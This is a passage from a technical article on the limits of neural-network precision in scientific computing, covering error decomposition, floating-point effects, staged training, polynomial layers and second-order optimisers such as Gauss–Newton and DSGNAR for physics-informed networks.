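Architecture error is the error that would remain with unlimited data and perfect training. The generalisation gap is the extra error from having only a limited sample, and optimisation error is the extra error from imperfect training. Michaud and colleagues ignore sampling luck because it averages to zero and shrinks as the data set grows. That is reasonable when a network fits new data about as well as its training data. But if a network memorises its training data, its training error is close to zero, and sampling luck takes a large negative value that hides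 the generalisation gap. Diagnosing a network therefore also requires measuring its error on new data.

The practical test is to change one thing at a time and see which error moves.

| Suspected cause | Change only this | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture error | Width or depth | Training and test error both fall, and better optimisers had not helped |
| Generalisation gap | Number of training examples or collocation points | Test error falls towards the training error |
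| Optimisation error | Optimiser or length of training | Training error falls |
| Rounding | Number format, from the same starting weights | Training continues past the point where it had stalled |

Suppose the surrogate for cladding temperature has a root-mean-square error of 5 °C on new runs. If its error on the training runs is 0.5 °C, it needs more training runs. If its error on the training runs is 4.8 °C, adding more would hardly help, and the developers should try a better optimiser or a wider network.

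To decide between those two remedies, the developers can train the full-sized network on artificial data generated by a smaller network of the same type. The larger network can represent the smaller one, so its architecture error on this data is zero, and any remaining training error comes from optimisation or rounding.

### What a network can represent

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Common activations are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. Neurons between the input and the output form hidden layers. By the universal approximation theorem, one hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any accuracy, even at the point where the error is largest.

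This theorem gives no limit on the number of neurons and no way to find the weights, and it assumes exact arithmetic, so it is not a good reason to expect high precision, though engineers sometimes take it as one. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, add that newer theorems give the size of network needed for a given accuracy but do not suggest training methods that reliably reach the tolerances of computational science.

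Multiplication is a good example of the difference between representing a function and learning it. Michaud and colleagues describe a network, which Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick published in 2017, that multiplies two numbers with only four hidden neurons. For a smooth activation $\sigma$ and a small number $\lambda$,

$$
xy \approx \frac{\sigma(\lambda(x+y)) + \sigma(-\lambda(x+y)) - \sigma(\lambda(x-y)) - \sigma(-\lambda(x-y))}{4\lambda^2\,\sigma''(0)}.
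$$

Close to zero, $\sigma(s) + \sigma(-s)$ is nearly a constant plus $\sigma''(0)s^2$. The constants cancel, leaving a multiple of $xy$ because $(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2 = 4xy$. If $\sigma''(0)$ is zero, as for tanh, adding a constant to every input fixes this. The approximation becomes exact as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, but the weights into the neurons also go to zero and the weights out of them grow like $1/\lambda^2$.

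In exact arithmetic, the architecture error can therefore be made arbitrarily small. But in floating point, the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers and multiplies the difference by a huge weight. The next table shows this calculation for $x = y = 1$ in double precision, using the activation $\ln(1+e^s)$.

| $\lambda$ | Outgoing weight | Approximation error | Rounding error, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
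| 0.1 | 100 | 1.7e-3 | 4e-14 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.7e-5 | 4e-12 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1.7e-7 | 4e-10 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 1.7e-9 | 4e-8 |

The best compromise gives an error of about 1e-8, so even with ideal weights this network loses half of double precision's digits. In single precision it is accurate to only three or four digits. A larger network can be more accurate because extra neurons can cancel the leading approximation error, which allows a larger $\lambda$.

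Training leaves a much larger error than rounding alone would. Three copies of the network side by side, with twelve hidden neurons in all, can compute $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_3y_3$. Michaud and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on this formula. The error fell smoothly as width increased and stayed at least ten orders of magnitude above the limit of double precision. If architecture error had been the obstacle, the error should have dropped abruptly once the network was wide enough. The width test in the first table can therefore mislead, since a wider network may have a lower error only because it is easier to train.

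A more recent construction avoids the four-neuron network's loss of digits. *Constructing Machine-Precision Neural Networks with Quasi-Interpolants* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit weights for a standard fully connected network that provably interpolates data to machine precision and works in floating-point arithmetic. Quasi-interpolation builds a function from shifted copies of one basic shape, with coefficients taken directly from the data. The number of parameters grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, so an error of 1e-16 takes about four times as many parameters as an error of 1e-4. If the error fell as the inverse square of the number of parameters, the same improvement would take a million times as many.

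The construction depends on a bandwidth, which sets how much the copies overlap. Too little overlap leaves a false pattern from the spacing of the copies, called aliasing error, while too much makes the copies almost indistinguishable and the problem ill-conditioned. Deng and colleagues found that at the best bandwidth the weights must grow as the network gets wider. In the trained networks they examined, the weights did not grow this way, and the networks showed rank saturation, meaning that additional neurons mostly reproduced combinations of what existing neurons already computed. They conclude that optimisation, rather than what networks can represent, explains the failures of precision. This is convincing for the simple interpolation tasks they studied, but less convincing for a complicated flow.

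An engineer can look for the same symptom by recording the last hidden layer's outputs for many inputs and counting how many are numerically independent. If the count stops rising as the network gets wider, the extra neurons add little.

Proofs of what networks can represent in exact arithmetic do not carry over when every operation rounds its result. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) gives the example $(1/\delta) \times (1 + \delta - 1)$, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic but returns 0 if $\delta$ is too small to change the stored value of 1. Even so, *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proved that floating-point networks can return the correctly rounded value of any real function for inputs between −1 and 1. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks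 with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, extended such results to real hardware, where the order of additions varies and activations are computed with slight errors. Their results cover most common activations, including ReLU and tanh.

Rounding therefore does not, in principle, prevent a network from being correct to the last digit. But these theorems cover arbitrary functions, and there are about 2.1 billion single-precision numbers between −1 and 1. An architecture that can represent every function on them needs enough parameters to store 2.1 billion unrelated answers. Physical functions are far more regular, so the theorems are of little use for estimating how large a network a real problem needs.

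### Why training stops short

Training moves the weights downhill on the loss surface, and the shape of that surface determines how low the loss gets. To measure the shape near a good solution, Michaud and colleagues trained a tanh network with hidden layers 40 neurons wide to copy one with hidden layers 3 neurons wide. They used 30,000 steps of Adam, the most common optimiser, which is a first-order method: it uses the slope of the loss but not its curvature. They then computed the curvature in every direction from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

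The loss curved steeply in a few directions and was almost flat in most others. Michaud and colleagues compare this to a canyon with steep walls and a long, nearly level floor. The gradient points mainly toward the walls, so a first-order optimiser tends to bounce between the walls and make little progress along the floor.

If the curvature across the canyon is a million times the curvature along it, plain gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting across the canyon. Each step then reduces the remaining distance along the floor by only about a millionth, so reducing it tenfold takes 2.3 million steps. Second-order optimisers rescale the steps to avoid this problem. But in a small curve-fitting test, one of them, BFGS, also stopped at an error of about 1e-7 in double precision, because rounding prevented further progress.

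A related problem is spectral bias, which means that networks tend to learn broad, smooth features quickly and fine detail slowly. In a simplified model of training, each pattern in the error shrinks at its own rate, so a fine ripple that shrinks a thousand times more slowly than a broad pattern needs a thousand times as many steps to shrink by the same factor. If plots of the error during training show mostly short ripples that are still shrinking slowly, spectral bias is a likely cause. Researchers have blamed it for the failure of PINNs on rapidly varying solutions.

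Fine detail cannot be the whole explanation, though, because small networks also have trouble fitting a straight line. In *DeePoly*, Liu and Yong (2025) trained tanh networks with one to three hidden layers of one to three neurons each to learn $y = x$. They used Adam and L-BFGS, a second-order optimiser that estimates curvature from its recent steps. The table gives the mean absolute error for four of their nine networks.

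| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Adam, single precision | Adam, double precision | L-BFGS, single precision | L-BFGS, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6e-2 | 2.3e-2 | 3.4e-4 | 3.4e-4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0e-2 | 1.5e-2 | 3.6e-4 | 5.7e-4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.2e-2 | 8.3e-4 | 9.0e-4 | 4.0e-5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1e-3 | 2.7e-3 | 7.2e-4 | 3.6e-5 |

The best result was 3.6e-5, but a single neuron can do far better, even in single precision. It computes $w_1 \tanh(w_2 x)$, which approaches $x$ as $w_2$ goes to zero and $w_1 = 1/w_2$ goes to infinity. With $w_2 = 0.0005$ and $w_1 = 2{,}000$, the error at $x = 1$ is about 8e-8, close to the rounding error of single precision. Architecture error therefore does not explain the result. Changing the number format also made no difference for the single neuron with L-BFGS.

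The weights are hard to find because $w_1$ and $w_2$ have to change together. If $w_2$ alone moves from 0.0005 to 0.000501, the slope of the line becomes 1.002, and the error at $x = 1$ rises from 8e-8 to 0.002. Liu and Yong describe the good solutions as lying along an extremely narrow ridge. They also report that double precision improved accuracy about tenfold, but their L-BFGS results are more mixed. Double precision lowered the error in four networks, raised it in four and left it unchanged in one. It clearly helped some of the wider networks, but it did not reliably solve the optimisation problem.

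### How much a set of samples can reveal

Adcock and Dexter tested whether larger networks reach the accuracy that approximation theory predicts. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on smooth and piecewise smooth functions in various dimensions, in both single and double precision. Even on extremely smooth functions, the networks typically reached no more than four digits of accuracy. Polynomials fitted to the same kind of data by compressed sensing, which looks for a solution with few important terms, reliably reached six or seven.

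Some of Adcock and Dexter's networks were wide and deep enough to reach a training loss of about machine epsilon, but they overfitted badly and produced visible artefacts between the data points. The generalisation gap therefore limited the accuracy of those networks. Adcock and Dexter also proved that a particular network and training procedure can match compressed sensing on very smooth functions. This method imitates polynomials, so it shares their weakness on functions with jumps, which ordinary networks handle better.

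Adcock and Dexter's four-digit ceiling applies to one type of network and loss. They expected some other activations and architectures to do better, and some have. The PINN mentioned earlier, for example, reached an error of 4.75e-7 in single precision.

The number of samples sets a stricter limit. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) studied the functions that ReLU networks can approximate well. To guarantee a maximum error of $\varepsilon$ on every such function of $d$ inputs, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples. With three inputs and a maximum error of 0.001, that is around a billion samples.

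The reason is that a fairly small network can represent a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is $\varepsilon$ high and about $\varepsilon$ wide, an algorithm can rule it out only by sampling at intervals of about $\varepsilon$ in every direction, whichever optimiser it uses.

The limit is milder for average error. The best guaranteed error can fall nearly as fast as $m^{-1/2}$ for $m$ samples, whatever the number of inputs. But at that rate, each additional digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as much data. According to Grohs and Voigtlaender, restricting the network's depth or penalising large weights does not remove the limits.

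Their theorem assumes that the user knows nothing about the function except that networks can approximate it well. Engineers usually know more. If the function has many bounded derivatives, polynomial methods can use that smoothness and need far fewer samples. The theorem is most relevant to a surrogate whose output might change sharply somewhere between the runs it was trained on, such as one that predicts cladding temperature, which can change sharply near its limit.

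Using an equation instead of solved examples does not by itself let PINNs avoid the problem. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) also counts samples of a differential operator applied to the function as limited information, and a PINN's residuals at its collocation points are such samples. The equation and its boundary conditions can still rule out most spikes, but only if training enforces the equation between the points as well as at them.

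### Accurate networks that no algorithm can find

For some problems, no amount of data or computing time is enough. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) studied problems with fewer measurements than unknowns, as in a fast MRI scan. The measurements are $y = Ax$, possibly with noise, where $x$ is the image and the matrix $A$ describes the scanner. Many images can fit the same measurements, and a standard way to choose among them is to minimise a quantity that favours images with few non-zero terms. Accurate networks for this task always exist.

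Colbrook and colleagues proved that computing them can be impossible. For any whole number $K$ greater than 2, there is a class of problems in which all of the following hold:

- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can produce a network correct to $K$ digits with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can produce a network correct to $K-1$ digits, but it may need arbitrarily many training data.
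- An algorithm can produce a network correct to $K-2$ digits from a fixed number of samples, which can be as small as one.

The problems are well-conditioned by the standard measures, and the result applies to every network architecture. The difficulty is that the algorithm can read any finite number of digits of $A$ and $y$, but never infinitely many.

For example, suppose the task is to minimise $|x_1| + |x_2|$ subject to $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ both very close to 1. The answer is close to $(1, 0)$ if $a_1$ is slightly larger, and close to $(0, 1)$ if $a_2$ is. When $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree in every digit the algorithm has read, it cannot determine which answer is right, so any output is wrong by at least about 0.7 in one of the two cases. Scaling the problem down moves this error to a later digit of the answer.

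Colbrook's lecture slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* report a numerical test with inputs accurate to about 10, 20 or 30 binary digits. For a problem class with a barrier at 0.001, the two types of network had errors of 0.0030 and 0.0026, and more accurate inputs did not reduce them.

The theorem concerns the worst case in classes of problems chosen for each $K$, so it does not put a general limit on the precision of networks. The barrier can lie at the third digit or the thirtieth. The theorem also covers only minimisation problems of this type, not fitting a smooth function or solving a differential equation. Many practical scans avoid the barrier because their matrix $A$ satisfies a condition that prevents two very different sparse images from giving nearly the same measurements. Under that condition, an algorithm by Colbrook and colleagues builds stable networks whose error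 falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how sparse the image is. Engineers therefore need to check the condition for the actual scanner and type of image before relying on a network for such a problem.

*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related result for ordinary training. For a certain shallow network, no algorithm can always compute the weights that minimise the loss. The theorem does not rule out finding other weights that give nearly the same function, so it has limited implications for accuracy.

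### Single precision or too few points?

Two papers disagree about why PINNs sometimes settle on a wrong solution despite a very low training loss. Both have good evidence, but from different experiments.

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu and colleagues trained the same plain PINN in single and double precision on four standard equations, using a 101 × 101 grid of collocation points. The table shows the average relative L2 errors.

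| Equation | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| Convection | 76% | 0.7% |
| Reaction | 98% | 5.0% |
| Wave | 28% | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 5.5% |

Xu and colleagues took a PINN that had failed on the convection equation in single precision and continued training it in double precision. The loss kept falling slowly, without first rising, and the error dropped steeply. The failed network had been on a nearly flat part of the same basin as the true solution, where small changes in loss correspond to large changes in error. Many researchers had thought that such PINNs were stuck in a false minimum, separated from the true solution by a barrier of higher loss.

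Xu and colleagues attribute the early stop to the optimiser's convergence test. L-BFGS, as commonly implemented, stops when changes fall below 1e-7, which is less than single precision's machine epsilon of 1.2e-7. Comparing these two numbers gives weaker evidence than the restart, since a weight of 0.01 can still change by 1e-9 in single precision. But two newer architectures that had worked in single precision failed when they were switched to TF32, which has only about three decimal digits of precision. That supports the view that precision matters, whatever the exact mechanism.

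In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara measured the loss at points not used in training, which they had not seen done in earlier work on PINNs. They trained a PINN on the convection equation in single precision with 400 collocation points inside the domain. The training loss fell while the loss at new points stayed high. The residual dipped sharply at the collocation points and was large between them, so the network satisfied the equation almost only at those points.

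Andersen and Matsubara then tried the wave equation in double precision on a 12 × 12 grid (144 points). The run failed, although Xu and colleagues had succeeded with 10,201 points. When Andersen and Matsubara added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each point, the run succeeded with the same 144 points. On the convection equation, similar penalties worked in single precision too.

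The comparison between 10,201 and 144 points is not perfectly controlled, since the two teams used different networks and software. The 144-point grid is also very coarse. The solution's faster component oscillates three times during the simulation, which leaves only four points per oscillation, so a flexible network can go wrong between them. But the network failed in double precision without the penalty and succeeded with it, which shows that the 144 points contained enough information and that double precision alone is not sufficient.

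However, overfitting does not easily explain the results of Xu and colleagues, because they used the same grid in both formats and changed only the precision. Andersen and Matsubara partly accept this. On the Allen–Cahn equation, with 4,096 points in single precision, they found that the training loss and the loss at new points stalled together. They call this a genuine optimisation problem, and switching to double precision fixed it. So single precision can make training stall early on a dense grid, and too few points can cause overfitting in either format. Neither paper shows that its explanation covers every failure.

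To find out why a PINN failed, a user can compare the residual at the training points with the residual at many new random points; Andersen and Matsubara used 10,000. If the residual is much larger at the new points, the PINN needs more training points or a penalty. If both residuals are equally high, the next things to try are double precision and a better optimiser. If both are low and the solution is still wrong, the equation may be ill-conditioned, and the user has to find out how large an error in the solution is possible with a residual that small.

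## Training a network to near machine precision

When training stalls, a larger network or a longer run seldom helps much. Researchers have had more success fitting the solution in several stages, representing it differently, or using second-order optimisers. Small networks trained with second-order optimisers to solve one known equation have reached relative errors near 1e-16.

### Fitting in stages

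A typical network fits a smooth function to about four digits and then almost stops improving. A second network can learn the remainder, the true value minus the first network's output. Standard training works poorly on very small targets, so researchers divide the remainder by its typical size before training the second network on it. They then multiply the second network's output by the same size and add it to the first network's output. Michaud and colleagues used this method in 2022 and called it boosting, after an older technique for combining many simple models.

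Suppose three stages reduce the largest error to 1e-4, 1e-8 and 1e-12. At an input where the true value is 0.731058578630, the calculation might run as follows.

| Stage | Value to fit | Divided by | Network's target | Network's output | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731058578630 | 1 | 0.731058578630 | 0.731122578630 | −6.4e-5 |
| 2 | −6.4e-5 | 1e-4 | −0.64 | −0.64003 | 3e-9 |
| 3 | 3e-9 | 1e-8 | 0.3 | 0.29996 | 4e-13 |

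Each network is correct to only about four digits, but their sum is correct to twelve. Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026), in *HiPreNets*, show why the errors multiply. If the current sum has a largest error of $e_i$, and the next network fits the scaled remainder to within $\epsilon_i$, the new sum has a largest error of

$$e_{i+1} = \epsilon_i\, e_i.$$

Any $\epsilon_i$ below 1 therefore improves the result. In the example, every $\epsilon_i$ is 1e-4.

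Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, fitted the function $\sin(2x+1) + 0.2e^{1.3x}$ from 300 noise-free points, using three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The error stalled at about 1e-4, even with larger networks, more data and other optimisers. Later stages are harder, mainly because spectral bias leaves a higher-frequency error after each stage.

An ordinary second network fits such ripples poorly even after rescaling, because its weights start out small and its output varies slowly. Wang and Lai therefore multiply the weights into the first hidden layer by a factor based on the remainder's main frequency, and use a sine as that layer's activation. This second network reduced the error to about 1e-7, the limit of single precision. The two networks together had about 2,400 weights, fewer than the 2,700 of a larger single network that had stalled. After switching to double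 precision and adding a third and a fourth network, Wang and Lai reduced the error to nearly 1e-16.

In staged training, the measured error fell roughly as $\exp(-\sqrt{n}/25)$ after $n$ steps, which gives an error of 1e-10 after about 330,000 steps. A single network's error fell as $1/n$, so the same accuracy would take around ten billion steps.

Faster ripples also need more data. Wang and Lai recommend about ten points per ripple. In one dimension, 50 ripples need only 500 points, but 50 ripples in each of three directions need $500^3$, or 125 million. If the scaling factor is too large for the number of points, the network fits the points almost perfectly but is badly wrong between them.

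The training values must also be accurate enough, because each remainder is a difference between nearly equal numbers. In single precision, rounding errors near 1 reach about 6e-8, so a remainder of 1e-8 would be entirely rounding error. In double precision, a remainder of 1e-12 still has about four correct digits, enough for one more stage. Measurement noise has the same effect. If a sensor is accurate to 0.1%, the first remainder of 1e-4 is already smaller than the noise, so a second network would mostly learn noise.

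Wang and Lai scale each remainder by its root-mean-square size. Mulle and colleagues use its largest value instead, because they care about the maximum error, and they concentrate training where the error is high. They do this by giving bad points more weight, sampling more often near them, or training an extra network on a small troublesome region. They list three reasons why a stage can still fail:

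- The network may be too small for the ripples.
- Training may settle on a solution with $\epsilon_i \ge 1$.
- The true maximum may lie between the data points, so that the measured $e_i$ is too low.

The error fell in all their experiments, but they do not claim that it always will. Their largest test used a 20-variable model of a power system. The staged network predicted the system's state five seconds ahead 238 times faster than a simulator that used forward Euler, a very simple time-stepping method.

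Staging is harder for a PINN because the true solution is unknown, and so the remainder is too. Wang and Lai estimate the remainder's size and frequency from the equation's residual, and they report errors near 1e-16 for PINNs as well. But a better optimiser can make staging unnecessary. *Variational Boosting for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) compared three PINNs on an easy version of Burgers' equation. A single network had an error of 91% when trained with Adam and 0.033% when trained with L-BFGS. A sum of several networks trained with Adam had an error of 0.12%.

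### Replacing the network with a polynomial

Liu, Baig and colleagues (2025), in *BWLER*, asked whether the network itself limits precision. They trained ordinary tanh networks with Adam to fit $\sin(4x)$ between −1 and 1 from 100 points. The best networks stalled at an error near 1e-8. Increasing the number of parameters more than 1,000-fold, to as many as 400,000, reduced the error only 10- to 100-fold. A polynomial of degree 20, which has 21 coefficients, can match $\sin(4x)$ with an error of about 1e-13.

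It is unclear what the 1e-8 measures. The paper's text calls it a relative error, and Liu and Baig, in *BWLer (Part 2)*, call it a root-mean-square error. But a figure caption in the paper calls it a mean squared error, which would make the typical error 1e-4, the level at which Wang and Lai's single network stalled.

BWLER, short for Barycentric Weight Layer, represents the solution by its values $f_j$ at fixed points $x_j$, called nodes, which lie closer together near the ends of the domain. A polynomial through those values gives the solution everywhere else:

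$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_j \dfrac{w_j}{x-x_j}\,f_j}{\sum_j \dfrac{w_j}{x-x_j}}.$$

The weights $w_j$ depend only on the nodes, so the user computes them once. Derivatives come from the polynomial, not from the network.

In the first of two versions, a network supplies the values at the nodes. With Adam alone, this version lowered the error on a wave equation from 52% to 0.03%, and on a convection equation from 114% to 3.9%. The second version, explicit BWLER, has no network, and training adjusts the node values directly. With a second-order optimiser, it reached errors of 2.0e-13 on the convection equation, 1.3e-11 on the wave equation and 6.9e-11 on a reaction equation. These results show that a PINN's loss function allows very high precision, but not that a network can reach it, because explicit BWLER is essentially a classical spectral method with a machine-learning optimiser.

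Extra nodes make the polynomial more accurate but also make the training problem worse conditioned. For linear equations, Liu and colleagues bound the maximum error by three terms:

$$O(\rho^{-N}) + \tilde{O}\bigl(N^{-(k+1-d)}\bigr) + \tilde{O}\bigl(e^{-t/\kappa(N)^2}\bigr).$$

Here $N+1$ is the number of nodes, $t$ is the number of gradient descent steps, and $\rho > 1$ measures how smooth the solution is. The equation contains derivatives up to order $d$, their approximation has order $k$, and $\kappa(N)$ is the condition number of the resulting problem. The first term is the error of the best polynomial, the second comes from approximating the derivatives, and the third is the error that training has not yet removed.

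If BWLER takes exact derivatives of the polynomial, the second term disappears but $\kappa$ grows as $N^{2d}$. For an equation with second derivatives, doubling the number of nodes then multiplies $\kappa$ by 16 and the number of training steps by 256. With simple finite differences, $\kappa$ grows only as $N^d$, so doubling the nodes multiplies the steps by only 16, but the second term then limits the accuracy. This helps explain why explicit BWLER still had an error of almost 100% on the wave equation after a million steps of Adam.

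BWLER also has the usual weaknesses of polynomials. Its error was 0.46% on Burgers' equation with a sharp front and 1.1% on a domain with four circular holes. Both errors are slightly lower than in earlier PINN results, but according to Liu and Baig, training took up to 100 times as long.

Liu and colleagues trained standard networks only with Adam, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the architecture fundamentally limits precision. Deng and colleagues had already shown, with explicit weights, that a standard network can represent such functions to machine precision, and better optimisers have since trained networks to errors well below 1e-8.

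### The Gauss–Newton step

Gauss–Newton training uses the fact that a PINN's loss is a sum of squares. Let the vector $r$ hold all the residuals, including those for the boundary and starting conditions, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2$. Let $J$, the Jacobian, be the matrix of their slopes, with one row per residual and one column per parameter. If the parameters move by a small step $p$, the residuals become approximately $r + Jp$, so the best step minimises

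$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r + Jp\rVert^2.$$

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the Gauss–Newton step, which satisfies $J^\top J\,p = -J^\top r$. If the step is long, the approximation $r + Jp$ may be poor. The Levenberg–Marquardt method therefore adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert p\rVert^2$ on its length, which gives

$$p = -(J^\top J + \lambda I)^{-1} J^\top r.$$

A large $\lambda$ gives a short step straight downhill, and a $\lambda$ near zero gives the full Gauss–Newton step.

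The effect of $\lambda$ is clear in the canyon-shaped loss described earlier, where the curvature is 1 across the canyon and 1e-6 along its floor. In a direction with curvature $c$, each step covers a fraction $c/(c+\lambda)$ of the distance to the lowest point of the approximation. Along the floor, a single step covers the whole distance when $\lambda = 0$, half when $\lambda$ = 1e-6, and only about 1% when $\lambda$ = 1e-4. Plain gradient descent needs millions of steps to cover most of that distance.

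Gauss–Newton ignores the second part of the loss's true curvature matrix, $\sum_j r_j \nabla^2 r_j$. This part vanishes as the residuals approach zero, so the method converges faster near an exact solution. A PINN with a fully known equation can come very close to zero residuals. If the loss also contains noisy measurements, the residuals level off at the size of the noise, and ignoring the second part continues to slow training.

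Rounding affects how the step should be computed. Suppose the residuals respond 1e10 times more strongly to one direction in parameter space than to another. Forming $J^\top J$ squares this ratio to 1e20, which is more than double precision can resolve, so the weaker direction is lost. Software can avoid this by using a singular value decomposition (SVD) of $J$ itself, which splits the matrix into independent directions.

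Quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS avoid computing $J$ by estimating the curvature from changes in the gradient. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes a variant that rescales this estimate at each step. This small change made PINNs converge much faster on a range of test equations. SSBroyden, a method of this type, has become a common choice for accurate PINNs.

### DSGNAR

DSGNAR (Doubly-Sketched Gauss–Newton with Adaptive Ratio) produced the single-precision error of 4.75e-7 mentioned earlier. It makes Levenberg–Marquardt steps practical to compute for networks with around 10,000 parameters. Webb, Jerad and Cartis developed it at Oxford and describe it in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*.

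Their double-precision run on Burgers' equation has 49,152 residuals and 11,285 parameters, so its Jacobian has 555 million entries. DSGNAR compresses this to a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, called a sketch, in two ways:

- **Rows.** Each row gets a random sign and is then added to a few of 4,000 running totals. If rows $a$ and $b$ end up in the same total, its square contains $a^\top a + b^\top b$ plus cross terms whose sign is random. The cross terms cancel on average, so the sketch approximately preserves $J^\top J$.
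- **Columns.** A random sign change, a shuffle and a cosine transform spread the information about each parameter over all the columns. DSGNAR then keeps 4,000 columns chosen at random.

The software adds the rows in batches and never stores the full Jacobian, so additional collocation points require few extra resources. In one timing test, it sketched a Jacobian with over a million rows and 252,503 columns in 7.8 seconds. Webb and colleagues use 32,768 points inside the domain and say that overfitting is not a real concern for PINNs. Their claim is reasonable with so many points, but Andersen and Matsubara's failures with 144 and 400 points show that it isn't true in general.

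Most methods take a step, divide the actual fall in the loss by the fall that the approximation predicted, and use this ratio to adjust $\lambda$. If the approximation predicted a fall of 1.0 and the loss fell by 0.1, the ratio is 0.1. DSGNAR instead sets a target ratio in advance, tries 24 step lengths, and picks the one that should come closest to the target. Trying 24 lengths takes little computation because they all use the same SVD.

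Training has two stages. The first uses a low target, 0.075 for double precision, so the steps are long and $\lambda$ is small. This stage aims to find a region where training needs very little damping, even if the loss falls slowly. Once $\lambda$ stops falling, the target rises to 0.5 and the second stage focuses on reducing the loss. Webb and colleagues argue that a large early fall in the loss can lead to a poor solution, because it takes the network into the nearest valley before the conditioning has improved. On Burgers' equation, the first stage took about 260 iterations. The second took only about 70, and the error fell by roughly nine orders of magnitude. In a test of different targets, lower ones gave better solutions but took more iterations. Switching from a low to a high target gave equally good solutions in fewer iterations.

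The next table gives the double-precision results and the times, excluding compilation, on one NVIDIA H100 processor. Webb and colleagues took the earlier errors from other PINN papers.

| Equation | Earlier relative L2 error | DSGNAR | Time (seconds) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 5 dimensions | about 1e-7 | 3.0e-16 | 407 | 13,313 |
| Wave | 6.7e-6 | 1.2e-15 | 635 | 11,225 |
| Poisson, several length scales | about 1e-3 | 4.5e-14 | 281 | 11,825 |
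| Burgers | 1.6e-8 | 8.0e-14 | 346 | 11,285 |
| Poisson, 10 dimensions | about 1e-5 | 6.0e-12 | 3,240 | 17,241 |
| Korteweg–de Vries (shallow-water waves) | 1.5e-4 | 8.2e-11 | 1,210 | 11,285 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic) | 6.5e-4 | 5.1e-7 | 5,227 | 15,265 |
| Navier–Stokes, flow in a cavity | 1.4e-2 | 1.1e-4 | 403 | 9,219 |

The most accurate results are less general than they look because the exact solutions suit the networks used. The solution of the 5-dimensional problem is a sum of five cosines, and the network combines cosines multiplied by bell-shaped curves. Five of its 1,024 terms, with very wide curves, would nearly reproduce the solution. The 10-dimensional solution is $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + \dots + x_9x_{10}$, and the network adds up products of functions of one variable. Finding the right weights to twelve digits is still impressive, but an engineer with an unfamiliar 10-dimensional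 problem should not expect the same accuracy.

Small changes to a problem can also reduce accuracy by more than two digits. When Webb and colleagues added 2 to the starting velocity in Burgers' equation, the error rose about 150-fold, to 1.25e-11, even though the new solution is mathematically the old one drifting sideways at a constant speed. Doubling the highest frequency in the Poisson problem with several length scales raised the error about 400-fold.

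For the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the time span was split into 16 intervals, each starting where the previous one ended. Chaos amplifies small errors, so the later intervals were less accurate.

The cavity problem describes a fluid in a square box whose lid slides sideways. Here $\lambda$ could not fall nearly as far as in the other problems. Webb and colleagues think the obstacle is now the PINN loss itself, which has to balance momentum, conservation of mass and the conditions at the walls. A smaller sketch gave an error of 6.3e-4 in 80 seconds and may be the better choice if three digits are enough.

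### How far the results agree

Methods are easiest to compare on Burgers' equation, as long as the tests use the same viscosity. A lower viscosity makes the front in the solution sharper and harder to fit. DSGNAR's test used 0.01, but many papers use $0.01/\pi$, about 0.0032, which makes the front roughly three times thinner.

At the lower viscosity, *From Non-Convex Self-Concordant Regularization to Scalable Quasi-Newton Training of PINNs* (2026) reports errors of 1.56e-8 for BFGS, 1.40e-8 for SSBroyden and 2.25e-9 for SCORE, a new quasi-Newton method. *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) reports 1.5e-8 for SSBroyden with adaptive sampling, which places more weight on points with large residuals. An error of around 1e-8 on this problem is therefore well supported. The earlier error of 1.6e-8 in the DSGNAR table is close to these, so it may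 also come from the lower viscosity. If so, part of DSGNAR's improvement comes from solving an easier problem, though a threefold difference in viscosity seems unlikely to explain five orders of magnitude. Webb and colleagues have published their code, so users can test it at the viscosity they need.

Most papers change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026), in *PINNeval*, propose a standard for testing one part of PINN training while keeping the other parts competitive. One of their studies tested an earlier claim that small networks with quasi-Newton optimisers and double precision are impractical for complex equations. They compared two complete set-ups on nine problems, with five runs of each:

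- a network with three layers of width 256, in an architecture called PirateNet that was designed for PINNs, trained in single precision with SOAP, a newer relative of Adam
- a plain network with five layers of width 64, trained in double precision with SOAP and then SSBroyden

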